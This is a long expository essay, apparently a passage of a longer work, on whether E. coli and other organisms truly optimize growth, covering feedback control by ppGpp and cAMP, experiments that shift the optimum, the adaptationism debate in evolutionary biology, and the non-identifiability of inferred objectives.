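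The natural level of ppGpp therefore lies between two bad extremes, but it need not be the best level for growth. Towbin and colleagues found that deleting *relA*, a gene for one of the enzymes that make ppGpp, sped up growth on lactose, pyruvate, galactose and glycerol. Zhu and Dai, who used a different laboratory strain, saw no effect of the same deletion on growth when nutrients were limited.

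### How one signal can be enough

A simulation can show that a feedback loop finds the best share without making clear why. Huang and Lin (2026), in *Optimal Proteome Allocation in a Self-Replicating System By Internal Sensing*, give the reason in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The cell consists of metabolic proteins, ribosomes, housekeeping proteins, and a pool of amino acids and similar building blocks that makes up a fraction S of its mass. Housekeeping takes a constant share of protein production and leaves a share q for ribosomes and metabolic proteins together. The quality of the food, b, is the rate at which each unit of metabolic protein brings in new material. The top speed of the ribosomes is a, and k is the value of S at which they run at half that speed. In steady growth,

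growth rate = q / [1/(b(1 − S)) + (k + S)/(aS)]

A larger pool of amino acids lets ribosomes work faster, which reduces the second term in the brackets. It also leaves less of the cell's mass for proteins, which increases the first. Calculus gives the pool size that balances the two:

S/(1 − S) = √(kb/a)

The ribosome share that produces this pool is

q · [√(kb/a) + (1 + k)b/a] / [1 + 2√(kb/a) + (1 + k)b/a]

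This formula is of no direct use to the cell, because it contains b, and the cell in the model has no measurement of its food. But the equation for the best pool size also works in reverse. In a cell that already has the best share, b/a equals S²/(k(1 − S)²). Substitute this for b/a in the long formula, and it shrinks to a rule that depends on S alone:

ribosome share = q · S(k + S)/(k + S²)

Huang and Lin estimate that a is about 10 per hour in *E. coli*, k about 0.01 and q about 0.5. With these values, the rule and the long formula both give the following results:

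| Food quality b (per hour) | Amino-acid fraction S | Best ribosome share | Growth rate (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.057 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.251 | 2.26 |

Suppose a cell moves from food with b = 1 to food with b = 10. If it kept its ribosome share at 0.057, its growth rate would rise only from 0.43 to 0.56, and in the model amino acids would build up to 87 per cent of its mass. Under the rule, the ribosome share rises as the amino acid pool grows. The new ribosomes then use up amino acids faster, and the cell settles at S = 0.091 with a ribosome share of 0.251.

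There is an apparent gap in this argument. The rule comes from an equation that holds only in a cell that already has the best share, so during the change S is a misleading guide to b. The cell might seem liable to settle on a wrong share and stay there. It cannot, because any cell whose composition has stopped changing satisfies

b/a = wS/((k + S)(1 − S))

where w is the ratio of ribosomes to metabolic proteins. The rule makes w equal to S(k + S)/(k(1 − S)). Putting this into the equation gives S/(1 − S) = √(kb/a), which is the best pool size again. At any other pool size the cell's composition is still changing, and Huang and Lin prove that it always settles in the end.

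The cell never compares alternatives. A search would need estimates of the cell's growth rate for at least two ribosome shares, but the cell has one share at a time and adjusts it according to one concentration. It does not measure its growth rate or record whether the last adjustment helped. Even a swimming *E. coli* compares a recent reading with an older one, whereas this rule uses only the present value of S. Huang and Lin did the optimizing in the model, using calculus, and in a real cell evolution would have done it by selecting the curve that links amino acids to ribosomes.

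The rule works for any a and b, since only their ratio affects the best share, but it assumes particular values of q and k. A moderate error in k reduces growth only slightly. If k were really 0.03 and the rule still used 0.01, growth in the last two rows of the table would be less than 2 per cent below the maximum. Growth close to the maximum is therefore poor evidence that a cell's control is precise.

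This is the only rule based on S alone that always reaches the optimum. Huang and Lin also describe a family of rules that use the current ratio of ribosomes to metabolic proteins. All of them reach the same steady state, so cells following different rules would look identical in steady growth and would differ only in the hours after a change of food.

### One sensor for each thing that varies

A real cell faces changes in more than the quality of its food. *Maintaining maximal metabolic flux by gene expression control* (Planqué, Hulshof and colleagues, 2018) presents a general theory, called qORAC, of how a cell could cope. It concerns a metabolic pathway, a chain of reactions that share a limited supply of enzyme. For each set of outside conditions, one division of the enzyme gives the fastest flow through the pathway, and that division comes with a particular set of concentrations inside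 the cell. Some substances inside the cell act as sensors by controlling genes. In yeast, for example, galactose inside the cell controls the genes for taking up and processing galactose.

This control follows the same logic as Huang and Lin's rule. At each moment, the cell produces enzymes in the amounts that would be best if the current sensor levels came from a pathway already at its optimum. Enzyme production changes with the sensor levels, and for a large class of pathways, both can settle only at the optimum.

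According to the theory, a cell needs at least N sensor substances to stay at the optimum while N outside conditions vary independently. With fewer, two environments that require different enzymes can produce identical readings, so the cell must respond to both in the same way. Huang and Lin constructed such a case with a model cell that needs both carbon and nitrogen. In two environments, the best-adapted cell has the same pool of carbon building blocks and the same amount of carbon-processing protein, but its best ribosome share is 0.263 in one and 0.350 in the other. No rule based on those two quantities can be right in both environments. A rule based on the carbon and nitrogen pools can, so the choice of signals matters as well as their number. Planqué and colleagues likewise found a pathway that reached its optimum with one choice of sensors but not with another.

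They connect their theory to the *internal model principle* of engineering, which says roughly that a controller must incorporate knowledge of how the system it controls behaves. In qORAC, the curve that links sensors to enzyme production follows entirely from the properties of the pathway's enzymes. Similarly, Huang and Lin's rule contains k, a property of the ribosomes. A scientist could work out k by measuring the curve, but the cell does not do this, and nothing in the rule predicts what would happen under a different ribosome share.

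The theory treats the growth rate as given and considers one pathway at a time, so it does not explain how a whole cell comes to grow as fast as possible. But it does suggest where to look for failures. According to research that Planqué and colleagues cite, just three sensor substances control the central metabolism of *E. coli*. The bacterium meets many kinds of food, as well as changes in nitrogen supply, temperature and acidity. If three sensors have to handle all these conditions, some combinations of conditions should produce the wrong response.

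### Cutting the loop

One of the three sensors is cyclic AMP (cAMP). It activates a protein called CRP, which switches on many of the genes for taking up and breaking down carbon sources. Carbon compounds inside the cell reduce cAMP, so a cell that is well supplied with them makes less of the proteins these genes encode.

Towbin and colleagues tested whether this loop gives the fastest growth. They deleted the genes for the enzymes that make and break down cAMP, so the cells could no longer adjust its level, and added cAMP to the medium at ten different concentrations. This let them set CRP activity, which they tracked with a gene for a fluorescent protein. For each food, they plotted growth rate against CRP activity and compared the curve's peak with the growth rate of normal cells.

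On lactose, growth rate rose to a peak and then fell as CRP activity increased. Cells with too little CRP activity took up too little sugar, while those with too much had too few ribosomes and suffered from the toxic effects of excess enzyme. Normal cells had close to the best level of CRP activity and grew within 3 per cent of the peak rate.

The researchers then moved the peak by adding a chemical that blocks the protein through which lactose enters the cell. Growth slowed, and the best level of CRP activity rose with each of the three doses they tested. The normal cells' CRP activity also rose, staying close to the new peak each time. It also stayed close when the researchers made the cells overproduce the proteins for using lactose. Mutants whose CRP worked without cAMP, and so did not respond to the loop, were much more sensitive to the chemical.

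The bacterium passes this shifted-optimum test. Across a range of doses, its behaviour followed the optimum almost all the way, without new mutations. The existing feedback loop can explain this, though the result alone could reasonably suggest that the cell works out the best response to each new situation. Blocking lactose uptake lowers the carbon inside the cell, just as poorer food would, and the loop already responds correctly to that. Towbin and colleagues used a small mathematical model to show that such a loop finds the optimum at every rate of carbon supply if two conditions hold. The cell must make uptake proteins in proportion to CRP activity, and the concentration of carbon inside the cell that produces half the full effect must be the same for ribosomes, uptake and cAMP. Their best estimates for lactose come close to meeting both conditions.

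A well-tuned feedback rule also follows an optimum that moves, as long as the change affects the rule's signal and the rule's response suits that kind of change. Following a moved optimum therefore does not prove that a system is searching for it. Testing a dozen doses of the same chemical tests only one kind of change.

### Where the loop goes wrong

Normal cells grew within 5 per cent of the best rate on four of seven other foods (glucose, sorbitol, arabinose and maltotriose). They fell further short on pyruvate, glycerol and galactose, where Towbin and colleagues made cells grow 20 to 100 per cent faster by reducing CRP activity.

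The growth law held for all eight foods. On a plot of CRP activity against growth rate, the three failures lie on the same line as the successes, so the line shows what the feedback loop does, whether or not that is best for growth. This weakens any argument that infers optimal control from a tidy growth law, including the one based on ribosome share rising with growth rate.

Towbin and colleagues found that ordinary cells on glycerol have too much CRP activity, which helps explain why evolution could speed up their growth so much. They point out that strains that evolve faster growth on glycerol have less cAMP. Ordinary cells can make less cAMP, as they do on glucose, but on glycerol their feedback loop sets CRP activity too high, and it took selection to change that.

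The model also explains the failures. Cells without any cAMP can still grow on glycerol or pyruvate, because they make some of the necessary proteins regardless of CRP activity. They therefore need less CRP activity than the loop provides. The loop responds to the amount of carbon in the cell, so it cannot adjust for how much the genes for a particular food depend on CRP. The genes for using glucose also work partly without CRP, but the model predicts a smaller loss on richer foods, too small to detect in these experiments.

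The rule fails on galactose for a different reason. The genes for using galactose are most active at an intermediate level of cAMP. When carbon is short, the feedback loop raises cAMP. Above that level, more cAMP makes the genes less active, so the loop's response worsens the shortage.

If these explanations are right, changing a few genes should break good control or repair bad control, and Towbin and colleagues did both. They first gave cells a second copy of the sorbitol genes, controlled by a switch independent of CRP. With the switch off, growth on sorbitol was close to the best possible. With it on, the maximum growth rate rose and occurred at a lower level of CRP activity, as the model predicted, but the feedback loop did not bring CRP activity to that new optimum. They then repaired control on galactose by deleting *galS*, a gene whose product represses the galactose genes. The activity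 of those genes now rose steadily with cAMP, and the same loop that had failed on galactose brought growth close to its maximum.

We learn more about the mechanism from these two experiments than from the success on lactose. A cell that compared growth rates at different levels of CRP activity would have found the new peak on sorbitol, just as it would have found the old one. The actual cells kept responding to internal carbon as usual, although this no longer gave the fastest growth.

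### Eating the wrong sugar first

*E. coli* usually grows faster on glucose than on any other sugar, and it eats glucose first when it has a choice, so it seems to pick the food on which it can grow fastest. In *Glucose becomes one of the worst carbon sources for E.coli*, Bren, Park and colleagues (2016) found conditions that separate this preference from fast growth. They replaced ammonia, the best nitrogen source for *E. coli*, with a single amino acid (arginine, glutamate or proline). Glucose then gave the slowest growth of the nine carbon sources they tested. With either glutamate or proline, about 60 of 94 wild strains from various host animals also grew more slowly on glucose than on other sugars, and with arginine about 20 did.

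The E. coli ate glucose before maltotriose even when they grew faster on maltotriose. Given ammonia and a mixture of the two sugars, they grew at 0.86 per hour until the glucose ran out, and then at 0.37 on the maltotriose. Given arginine instead of ammonia, they still ate the glucose first, growing at 0.24 per hour, and sped up to 0.36 once it was gone.

The cause was too little cAMP. Cells short of nitrogen accumulate α-ketoglutarate, which they would otherwise combine with nitrogen to make amino acids. α-Ketoglutarate inhibits cAMP production. On glucose and arginine, its level was more than ten times as high as on glucose and ammonia, and CRP activity was about 30 times lower. When Bren and colleagues added cAMP to the medium, growth sped up by more than 40 per cent with arginine and by more than 80 per cent with glutamate or proline, but slowed with ammonia. Growth on proline or glutamate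 also sped up when they partly blocked the cells' uptake of glucose, which lowered α-ketoglutarate and raised CRP activity.

Bren and colleagues call this a "bug" in the control of cAMP. They suggest that the cell can stop taking in other sugars when carbon compounds build up but has no adequate way to do this for glucose, perhaps because *E. coli* rarely encounters glucose with a single poor nitrogen source in nature. They also note that a cell has far fewer regulators than possible combinations of conditions. This fits the pattern expected from qORAC, in which one signal responds to two conditions at once and cannot serve both. However, it does not confirm the theory's claim about how many sensors a cell needs, because *E. coli* has other signals for nitrogen and the problem may be how it uses them.

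### Preparing for change

Defenders of optimality reply that these experiments measured steady growth on a constant food supply, which wild bacteria seldom have. A cell that looks wasteful in the laboratory may be prepared for a change in conditions. If so, evolution tuned the feedback loop to do well across many environments, including some that no experimenter has tried. Some of the cell's apparent failures would then contribute to its success across those environments, but the cell would still not be searching for the best way to divide its protein budget.

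There is some evidence for this. Towbin and colleagues note that the odd response of the galactose genes lets a cell switch them on more quickly, which could help if galactose comes and goes. Making the proteins for using pyruvate regardless of CRP could let a cell use pyruvate alongside a better food. To test this, they added pyruvate to cells growing on lactose or arabinose, and the cells grew faster. Adding sorbitol, whose genes lack this feature, did not speed up growth. Slower growth can also go with faster switching, as in the bacteria that evolved on alternating glucose and acetate. According to *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, cells that grow slowly on a poor sugar such as mannose need much less time to switch to acetate than cells that grow fast on glucose.

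Mori and colleagues made the most precise case, and it concerns the constant φ₀ in the ribosome growth law. Because of this constant, slowly growing cells have more ribosomes than they need, and as many as 80 per cent may be inactive. The spare ribosomes slow steady growth, but they can start work at once when food arrives. If starving cells suddenly receive rich food for a time T, their mass grows by the factor

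1 + (λ₀/λ₁)(exp(λ₁T) − 1)

where λ₀ is the growth rate immediately after the food arrives and λ₁ is the rate they eventually reach. A larger reserve raises λ₀ and lowers λ₁ by the same amount, and without any reserve λ₁ would be about 2.9 per hour. When the researchers moved cells from ten poor foods to a rich broth, the initial jump in growth was close to what the number of ribosomes predicted.

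The reserve in *E. coli* corresponds to a λ₀ of about 0.43 per hour, which the formula gives as the best reserve for a feast of about 2.7 hours. A cell with half as much would do better only if the feast lasted longer than about 3.6 hours. A feast of 2.7 hours is plausible for the setting Mori and colleagues have in mind, the gut after a meal, where rich food lasts for a few hours. But nobody measured the typical feast over the bacterium's evolutionary past, and a larger or smaller reserve would have suited a feast of some other length. *Protein overabundance is driven by growth robustness* (2026) offers a rival explanation, treating excess protein mainly as protection against random variation in how much of each protein a cell makes. This protection would be useful even if the food never changed.

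The reply is less convincing for growth on glucose with poor nitrogen. Bren and colleagues looked for a hidden benefit of slow growth and found none. Cells that grew faster with added cAMP survived hydrogen peroxide better than untreated cells and reached the same final yield. Two tests cannot rule out every possible benefit, but these covered two of the most likely ones.

Cells also don't necessarily perform well when conditions change. Giordano, Mairet and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamical Allocation of Cellular Resources as an Optimal Control Problem*, calculated the best possible response to a sudden improvement in food. In their calculations, simple rules that are optimal in steady growth fell short of this response, while a more elaborate rule that used both the level of amino acids and the number of ribosomes came close to it. Giordano and colleagues see similarities between the more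 elaborate rule and control by ppGpp.

In *Suboptimal resource allocation in changing environments constrains response and growth in bacteria*, Balakrishnan, de Silva and colleagues (2021) studied a switch to a poorer food source. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose and has only acetate left, it stops growing for about three and a half hours. The genes it needs to use acetate become more active within five minutes, but growth is delayed because the cell can make little protein at that point, and much of what it makes doesn't help it use acetate. Cells that already had some of the right enzymes when the glucose ran out recovered sooner. The researchers conclude that *E. coli* does not maximize growth in changing conditions either, and instead follows fixed responses that may have suited its natural habitat.

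## The dispute over optimality explanations in evolutionary biology

When *E. coli* grows more slowly than it could on a steady food supply, defenders of optimality reply that it may be preparing for a change. They still hold that the bacterium is optimal but revise their view of what it is optimal for. Biologists have argued for decades about whether such revisions are good science or a way to protect a theory from the evidence. The dispute is difficult partly because people who call a trait optimal may mean that it is close to the best available, that natural selection made it so, or that the organism itself compares options and picks the best.

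Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The *E. coli* that evolved on glycerol reached nearly ideal fluxes through selection, but no cell compared alternatives. A flying fish falls back into the sea, which is the best place for it, but gravity explains this without selection. A chess novice compares several moves but often picks a bad one.

Selection can also be strong without producing the best trait in every individual. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene tend to survive better than people with two copies or none. But on average, only half the children of two people with one copy each will also have exactly one copy, so selection keeps the gene common but cannot give everyone the best combination.

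### The attack on adaptationism

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published the best-known attack on optimality explanations in 1979, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left as a by-product where rounded arches meet beneath a dome. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around them.

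Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of making the visitor's mistake. These biologists divided an organism into separate traits and proposed a use for each. If a trait seemed worse than it could be, they explained it as a compromise with some other trait. If that explanation failed, they looked for another based on usefulness, and often accepted one because it sounded plausible. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection matters, but wanted biologists to take other causes seriously too, such as chance changes in small populations (genetic drift), side effects of growth, and limits set by an inherited body plan. The tiny arms of *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, might have had some use without having shrunk because of it.

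John Maynard Smith had already offered a defence in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). An optimality model combines assumptions about which traits are possible, what selection maximizes and how offspring inherit the trait. In his view, experiments test these assumptions, not the general idea that nature optimizes. If the predictions fail, at least one assumption is wrong. Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith argued similarly in 1990 that biologists use the models to understand adaptations and the constraints on them, not to prove that selection produces optimal results.

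This defence makes sense of much everyday research, but it also means that successful predictions can't count much in favour of optimality, since failed ones can't count against it. The value of a revision also depends on whether separate evidence later supports it. Teusink and colleagues blocked a cycle of reactions in their model of *Lactobacillus* because the bacterium did not use it. If a separate experiment showed that the bacterium cannot run the cycle, they would have discovered a real constraint. Without such evidence, the change mainly makes the model match the measurements again.

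### When a model fails

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, tried to make optimality something that evidence could count against. They distinguish three statements about a trait, each stronger than the one before:

- selection played some role in its evolution;
- selection was an important cause of it;
- selection is a sufficient explanation of it, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than the available alternatives.

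They define adaptationism as the view that the strongest statement holds for most traits above the level of molecules.

A simple case shows how the statements differ. Suppose one version of a gene gives its carriers a small advantage s in a population of effective size N. If 2Ns is far below 1, chance outweighs selection, and a biologist can ignore selection without losing accuracy. If 2Ns is far above 1, selection is an important cause. If it is around 1, both matter. With an effective population size of 1,000, 2Ns equals 1 when the advantage is 0.05 per cent, and a model that included only selection would then predict the wrong average.

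Orzack and Sober call a model "censored" if it includes only selection, as an optimality model does. They consider an optimality model successful if its quantitative predictions fit the data and adding other causes, such as drift or genetic constraints, would not significantly improve those predictions. They regard a test of the general trend alone as very weak.

The proportion of sons that some parasitic wasps produce shows why the numbers matter. In these species, brothers compete to mate with females hatched from the same host. A mother who lays eggs there alone needs only enough sons to fertilize her daughters. When n unrelated mothers share a host, a simple version of William Hamilton's 1967 model gives the best proportion of sons as

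(n − 1) / 2n

The predicted optimum for the wasps is 25 per cent sons with two mothers and 37.5 per cent with four. If biologists found 40 per cent and 48 per cent instead, the proportion of sons would increase with the number of mothers, as predicted, but both figures would be well above the optimum.

The fit must also hold for individuals. Suppose a model predicts that wasps will dig 60 per cent of their nests and take over existing burrows for the other 40 per cent. A population could match this if every wasp used both methods in those proportions, or if 60 per cent of wasps always dug and the rest never did. Orzack and Sober accept only the first case as evidence that individuals are locally optimal, because in the second something other than selection may explain why the wasps differ. They knew of only two sets of studies that had checked for such differences, both on wasps. In one,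 Orzack and co-workers had found inherited differences in how females of a parasitic species adjusted their proportion of sons.

Their test also has problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that a model with additional causes is usually more complex, so it tends to fit existing data better even if the extra causes are not real. This can make the comparison unfair to the optimality model. Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected that local optimality and the importance of selection are separate claims, so a test of one should not assume the other.

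The standard may also be too high for what most biologists are trying to do. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that they seldom use a model to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait. More often they want it to represent the role of selection accurately, and they accept that other influences matter too. Poor numerical agreement would refute the claim that only selection was important, but the model might still represent selection's role accurately. Maynard Smith takes a failed model to show that one of its assumptions was mistaken. Orzack and Sober take it as evidence that the trait is not optimal, and they would count many such failures as evidence against adaptationism.

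### From selection to an individual with a goal

An optimality model usually leaves out the history of the trait it explains. *Optimality Explanations* gives the example of an animal choosing between two foods that take equally long to process. The food with more energy is the better choice, and the model assumes that the animal evolved to choose it, without describing the steps. Alan Grafen has tried to justify this shortcut with proofs that connect the mathematics of gene frequencies to the mathematics of choice.

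He starts from an equation by George Price. If p measures how much of a gene each parent carries and w is its number of offspring, selection changes the gene's average frequency by

Cov(w, p) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of offspring and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when carriers have more offspring than others. Suppose two organisms carry a gene and leave three offspring each, while two others lack it and leave one each. The covariance is 0.5 and the average is 2, so the equation gives a rise of 0.25. Counting confirms this: six of the eight offspring carry the gene, so its frequency has gone from 0.5 to 0.75.

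Grafen then describes an imaginary individual who picks the strategy with the highest fitness from a fixed set. He proves that if every organism has the best strategy in the set, selection changes no gene frequency, and no other strategy in the set would spread if it appeared. He also proves the converse. When organisms differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness. Grafen concludes that, with fitness and optimization properly defined, there is a very strong sense in which selection leads towards fitness optimization.

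The individual who chooses exists only in the mathematics. The proofs apply equally well to a plant, which chooses nothing, so they don't support the idea that real organisms compare strategies. They also don't guarantee that a population will reach the best strategy, since inheritance can prevent it, as the sickle-cell case shows.

Populations also change their own surroundings, which can change what is best. Metz (2008) worked out when selection simply maximizes the growth rate r. If X is a trait, E an environment and E₀ any fixed reference environment, r must have the form

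r(X, E) = α(r(X, E₀), E)

where α increases with its first argument. In other words, a change of environment may raise or lower every type's growth rate but may not change their order. Imagine that type A grows at 0.5 and type B at 0.4 when the population is sparse, but at 0.1 and 0.2 when it is crowded. The order reverses, so no single ranking of the two types predicts which will win. Metz derives a matching condition for the expected number of offspring over a lifetime, and he concludes that pure optimization works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple.

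Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) considers when biologists have good reason to treat organisms as agents with goals. He distinguishes this from talk of "Mother Nature" choosing among variants, which treats selection itself as the agent. In a passage quoted in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, he says that treating an organism as agent-like captures the fact that its evolved traits help it to survive and reproduce. His main condition is unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits contribute to one overall goal. Conflict inside an organism can break that unity. For example, some male mice carry a stretch of chromosome, the t haplotype, that reaches about 90 per cent of their offspring instead of the usual half, although mice with two copies often die or are sterile. Treating the whole mouse as an agent with a single goal would give the wrong prediction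 in this case.

An organism can meet Okasha's condition without planning anything, because the condition concerns what its traits contribute to. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues that goal-directed behaviour is too weak a sign of agency for a related reason. The paper represents behaviour as

B = f(Γ)

where Γ stands for everything the organism senses and f turns this into a response. If selection shaped f, then selection settled in advance what the organism would do, much as an engineer settles what a robot lawnmower will do. The paper reserves agency for deliberation, in which an organism weighs several goals in a situation for which selection could not have settled the response.

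On this account, a good response to a truly new environment suggests agency. But an old rule may also happen to suit a new situation. When Towbin and colleagues blocked lactose uptake with a chemical, *E. coli* adjusted almost perfectly because its feedback loop already responded to a shortage of carbon. The paper also presents bacterial chemotaxis as an example of deliberation, so it uses the word for much more than a search through possible actions.

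### The behavioural gambit

Biologists who study animal behaviour often work out the best action and predict that the animal will take it, without asking how the animal decides. This approach relies on two assumptions. The first, which Grafen named the "phenotypic gambit" in 1984, is that genetics does not prevent the best trait from evolving. The second is that an animal's psychological mechanisms do not stop it from behaving optimally when its behaviour changes within its lifetime, for instance through learning. Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau named this the "behavioural gambit" in 2013.

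Fawcett and his co-authors argued that this assumption is sometimes wrong and that biologists should treat the mechanism as what selection shapes. A learning rule has to serve in many situations, so selection may favour the rule that does best on average, even if it does badly in some of them. A model that considers one situation at a time will then predict behaviour that no available rule would produce. The feedback loop in *E. coli* also does badly in some situations, though it involves no psychology. A model that ignored the loop would wrongly predict near-maximal growth on pyruvate, glycerol and galactose.

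Vasconcelos, González and Macías, in *Evolved Psychological Mechanisms as Constraints on Optimization*, trace many such errors to confusion about what does the optimizing. Selection acted on past generations, so its success gives no reason to expect each animal to find the best action now. An evolved mechanism should produce good behaviour in conditions like those in which it evolved, but may produce poor behaviour elsewhere. They discuss experiments by Thomas Zentall in which several species prefer one piece of food to two. In one version, an animal prefers a desirable item alone to the same item plus a less desirable one.

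Zentall suggests that the animal averages the value of the items, so the extra food lowers the value it assigns to the larger meal. He regards this as a heuristic that works reasonably well in nature but fails in the laboratory. Vasconcelos and colleagues object that he has not explained when averaging would help, or how the animal chooses this heuristic over others. If an animal had a special rule for every problem, it would also need a way to choose among the rules. They consider this approach a variation of the behavioural gambit, because it assumes that existing mechanisms do not prevent natural selection from producing a tailor-made rule for each problem. They expect animals to rely on a few general learning processes instead. Such a process could still be a heuristic in the broad sense used here, since an animal can learn to repeat what worked without comparing the consequences of its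 options.

The gambit can be reasonable for predicting behaviour in familiar conditions. But a successful prediction provides no evidence about the mechanism behind the behaviour, because the model includes no assumptions about that mechanism.

### How to make a behaviour optimal

Another difficulty arises when researchers choose the objective after seeing the behaviour. An objective that gives every outcome the same score makes all behaviour optimal, because no alternative scores higher. Objectives that researchers might seriously propose can be nearly as permissive.

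Rudolf Kalman studied the problem for automatic controllers in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). Engineers usually choose a cost and calculate the controller that minimizes it. Kalman began with the controller and asked whether any cost of a standard kind would make it the best. Take a quantity x that drifts away from zero unless a controller pushes back with effort u:

dx/dt = x + u, with u = −kx

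Any k above 1 brings x back to zero. Let the cost be the total over time of qx² + u², where q, which cannot be negative, sets how much errors matter compared with effort. The controller is optimal if

q = k(k − 2)

A controller with k = 3 is optimal if squared errors are penalized three times as heavily as squared effort (q = 3), and every k above 2 is optimal for some positive q. A controller with k = 1.5 also works, but it would be optimal only if q were −0.75, which would reward errors.

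Kalman's result therefore rules out some controllers, but only because it restricts the form of the cost. If the cost may also include the product of x and u, the controller with k = 1.5 is optimal for the cost (u + 1.5x)², which is zero when u = −1.5x, as the controller prescribes, and positive otherwise. This is the same kind of objective as the bottle-cap objective.

Inverse flux balance analysis applies the same reversal to metabolism. The toy cell with 10 units of sugar and 30 of oxygen respired 5 units of sugar and fermented 5. Suppose an observer sees only this and tries to infer the objective, written as

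Z = ar + bf

where r is the sugar respired and f the sugar fermented. The observed behaviour is the best available whenever a ≥ b ≥ 0. Growth, with weights of 0.1 and 0.02, satisfies this condition, but so does simply using as much sugar as possible, with equal weights. The observation does exclude some objectives, such as one that values fermentation more than respiration. Changing the supply of sugar or oxygen would not narrow the possibilities further, because the same rule remains optimal for every objective in the range. The observer would need a different kind of experiment, such as one that changed what respiration yields.

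Zhao and colleagues do this for networks with many reactions. Measured fluxes are never exactly optimal, so they choose the weights that minimize the shortfall from the optimum. They require the weights to add up to 1, which rules out setting them all to zero. They first tested the method on simulated *E. coli* whose true objective was growth. It recovered growth on glucose, succinate and glycerol, but other objectives fitted equally well. On succinate, maximizing succinate uptake fitted as well as maximizing growth, since a cell must take up as much of its limiting food as possible to grow as much as possible. When they added noise to the fluxes, they could no longer identify growth as the objective above some level between 1 and 10 per cent.

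Zhao and colleagues then analysed the *E. coli* from Lenski's long-running experiment. Infinitely many objectives fitted each strain, but growth alone fitted neither the evolved strains nor their ancestor. The ancestor was already highly efficient by Harcombe and colleagues' measure, so a cell can be close to the maximum for one objective while others explain its exact fluxes better. The sets of possible objectives still separated strains that released much acetate from strains that released little. Zhao and colleagues warn against assuming that a cell evolved to do whatever the inferred objective gives weight to. In another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, releasing pyruvate could carry a large weight, although the pyruvate may be only overflow.

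An earlier study seems more favourable to growth, though the balance of materials may account for much of its success. In *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements*, Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues (2008) removed the growth reaction from a model of yeast and had a computer construct a new reaction as the objective. The computer reconstructed the missing reaction almost exactly from the measured fluxes but failed badly with random ones, so the method does not find growth in everything. However, once all the other fluxes are known, the missing reaction has to consume whatever they leave over, regardless of what the yeast maximizes. Random fluxes do not balance in this way, so a fairer control would have used random fluxes that do.

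Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied machines that learn what people want by watching them. They split an agent into a reward, which represents its preferences, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour. Many combinations of reward and planner fit the same behaviour. Consider someone who loses every game of chess against a child. She may want to lose and choose her moves accordingly, she may want to win but choose the worst move every time, or she may have no preference and follow a fixed rule that produces these moves. All three explanations predict every move correctly, so watching more games would not distinguish between them.

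Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account does not solve the problem, because such extreme accounts are about as simple as any that fit. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account, in which a person has ordinary preferences and makes particular kinds of mistake, is probably more complicated. To reach it, the observer needs assumptions, for example about what counts as a mistake, that cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone.

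A model with no objective can also fit the data well. Holme, in *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, recalls a dispute about why a few words are very common and most are rare. Benoit Mandelbrot derived the pattern by assuming that language is efficient, while Herbert Simon derived a similar one from a random growth process. Holme concludes that anyone who explains something as optimization has to show that optimization is happening.

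### Making a fit informative

Researchers can remove this flexibility by fixing the objective in advance, measuring the constraints separately and predicting something they did not use to build the model. Ibarra and colleagues came close to this standard with their glycerol prediction, whereas Schuetz and colleagues' match to acetate release fell short because they had tuned the oxygen limit. A constant objective would also fit the glycerol result, but it could not have predicted that result because it fits every possible result equally well.

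Such a success is good evidence that the trait is near-optimal for the stated objective. Suppose a cell near the optimum would match the prediction nine times in ten, and a cell with no tendency towards the optimum only one time in twenty. A match then multiplies the odds in favour of near-optimality by 18. If the researchers could have adjusted the model until it matched, both kinds of cell would have matched nearly every time, and a match would barely change the odds.

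The match alone is weaker evidence that selection produced the trait, because it does not show how the trait arose. The stronger evidence is the record of the glycerol population's gradual approach to the optimum and the inherited mutation that Teusink and colleagues found in *Lactobacillus*.

Behaviour that fits an optimality prediction is no evidence that the organism optimizes if an inherited rule would produce the same behaviour. A cell that calculated its best fluxes and a cell that followed a good rule would each match the prediction nine times in ten, so a match would not change the odds between the two explanations.

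## Experiments on people and animals that move the optimum

Tests that move the optimum for people and animals have to distinguish three strategies: planning, following a fixed rule, and trying things and repeating what worked. Experimenters therefore also control what the subject finds out about the change before acting.

Three drivers cross the same bridge to work every morning. One day the radio reports that the bridge has closed. The first driver follows a fixed routine and keeps going to the bridge every day. The second learns by trial and error, so she also goes to the bridge at first, but switches to the tunnel after a few wasted trips. The third thinks about where each road leads and takes the tunnel at once. After a fortnight, the second and third drivers can't be told apart by their routes. The first trip after the closure is the most informative because none of them has yet experienced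 the consequences of the change, so a good choice has to come from something the driver already knew.

Even taking the right route on the first trip doesn't prove that a driver plans. A driver who follows the rule "if the radio mentions the bridge, take the tunnel" would take the same route without thinking about where any road leads. Without the radio report, the planner would have driven to the bridge too.

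Four kinds of experiment have tested people or animals in this way. The three strategies lead to different behaviour in each:

| Change | Fixed rule | Trial-and-error learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A muscle stops helping | Uses it as before, at first and later | Uses it at first, then gradually less | Uses it until the loss is clear, then stops |
| A different walking rhythm becomes cheapest | Keeps the old rhythm throughout | Keeps it at first, then drifts to the new one | Keeps it until the new costs are clear, then switches |
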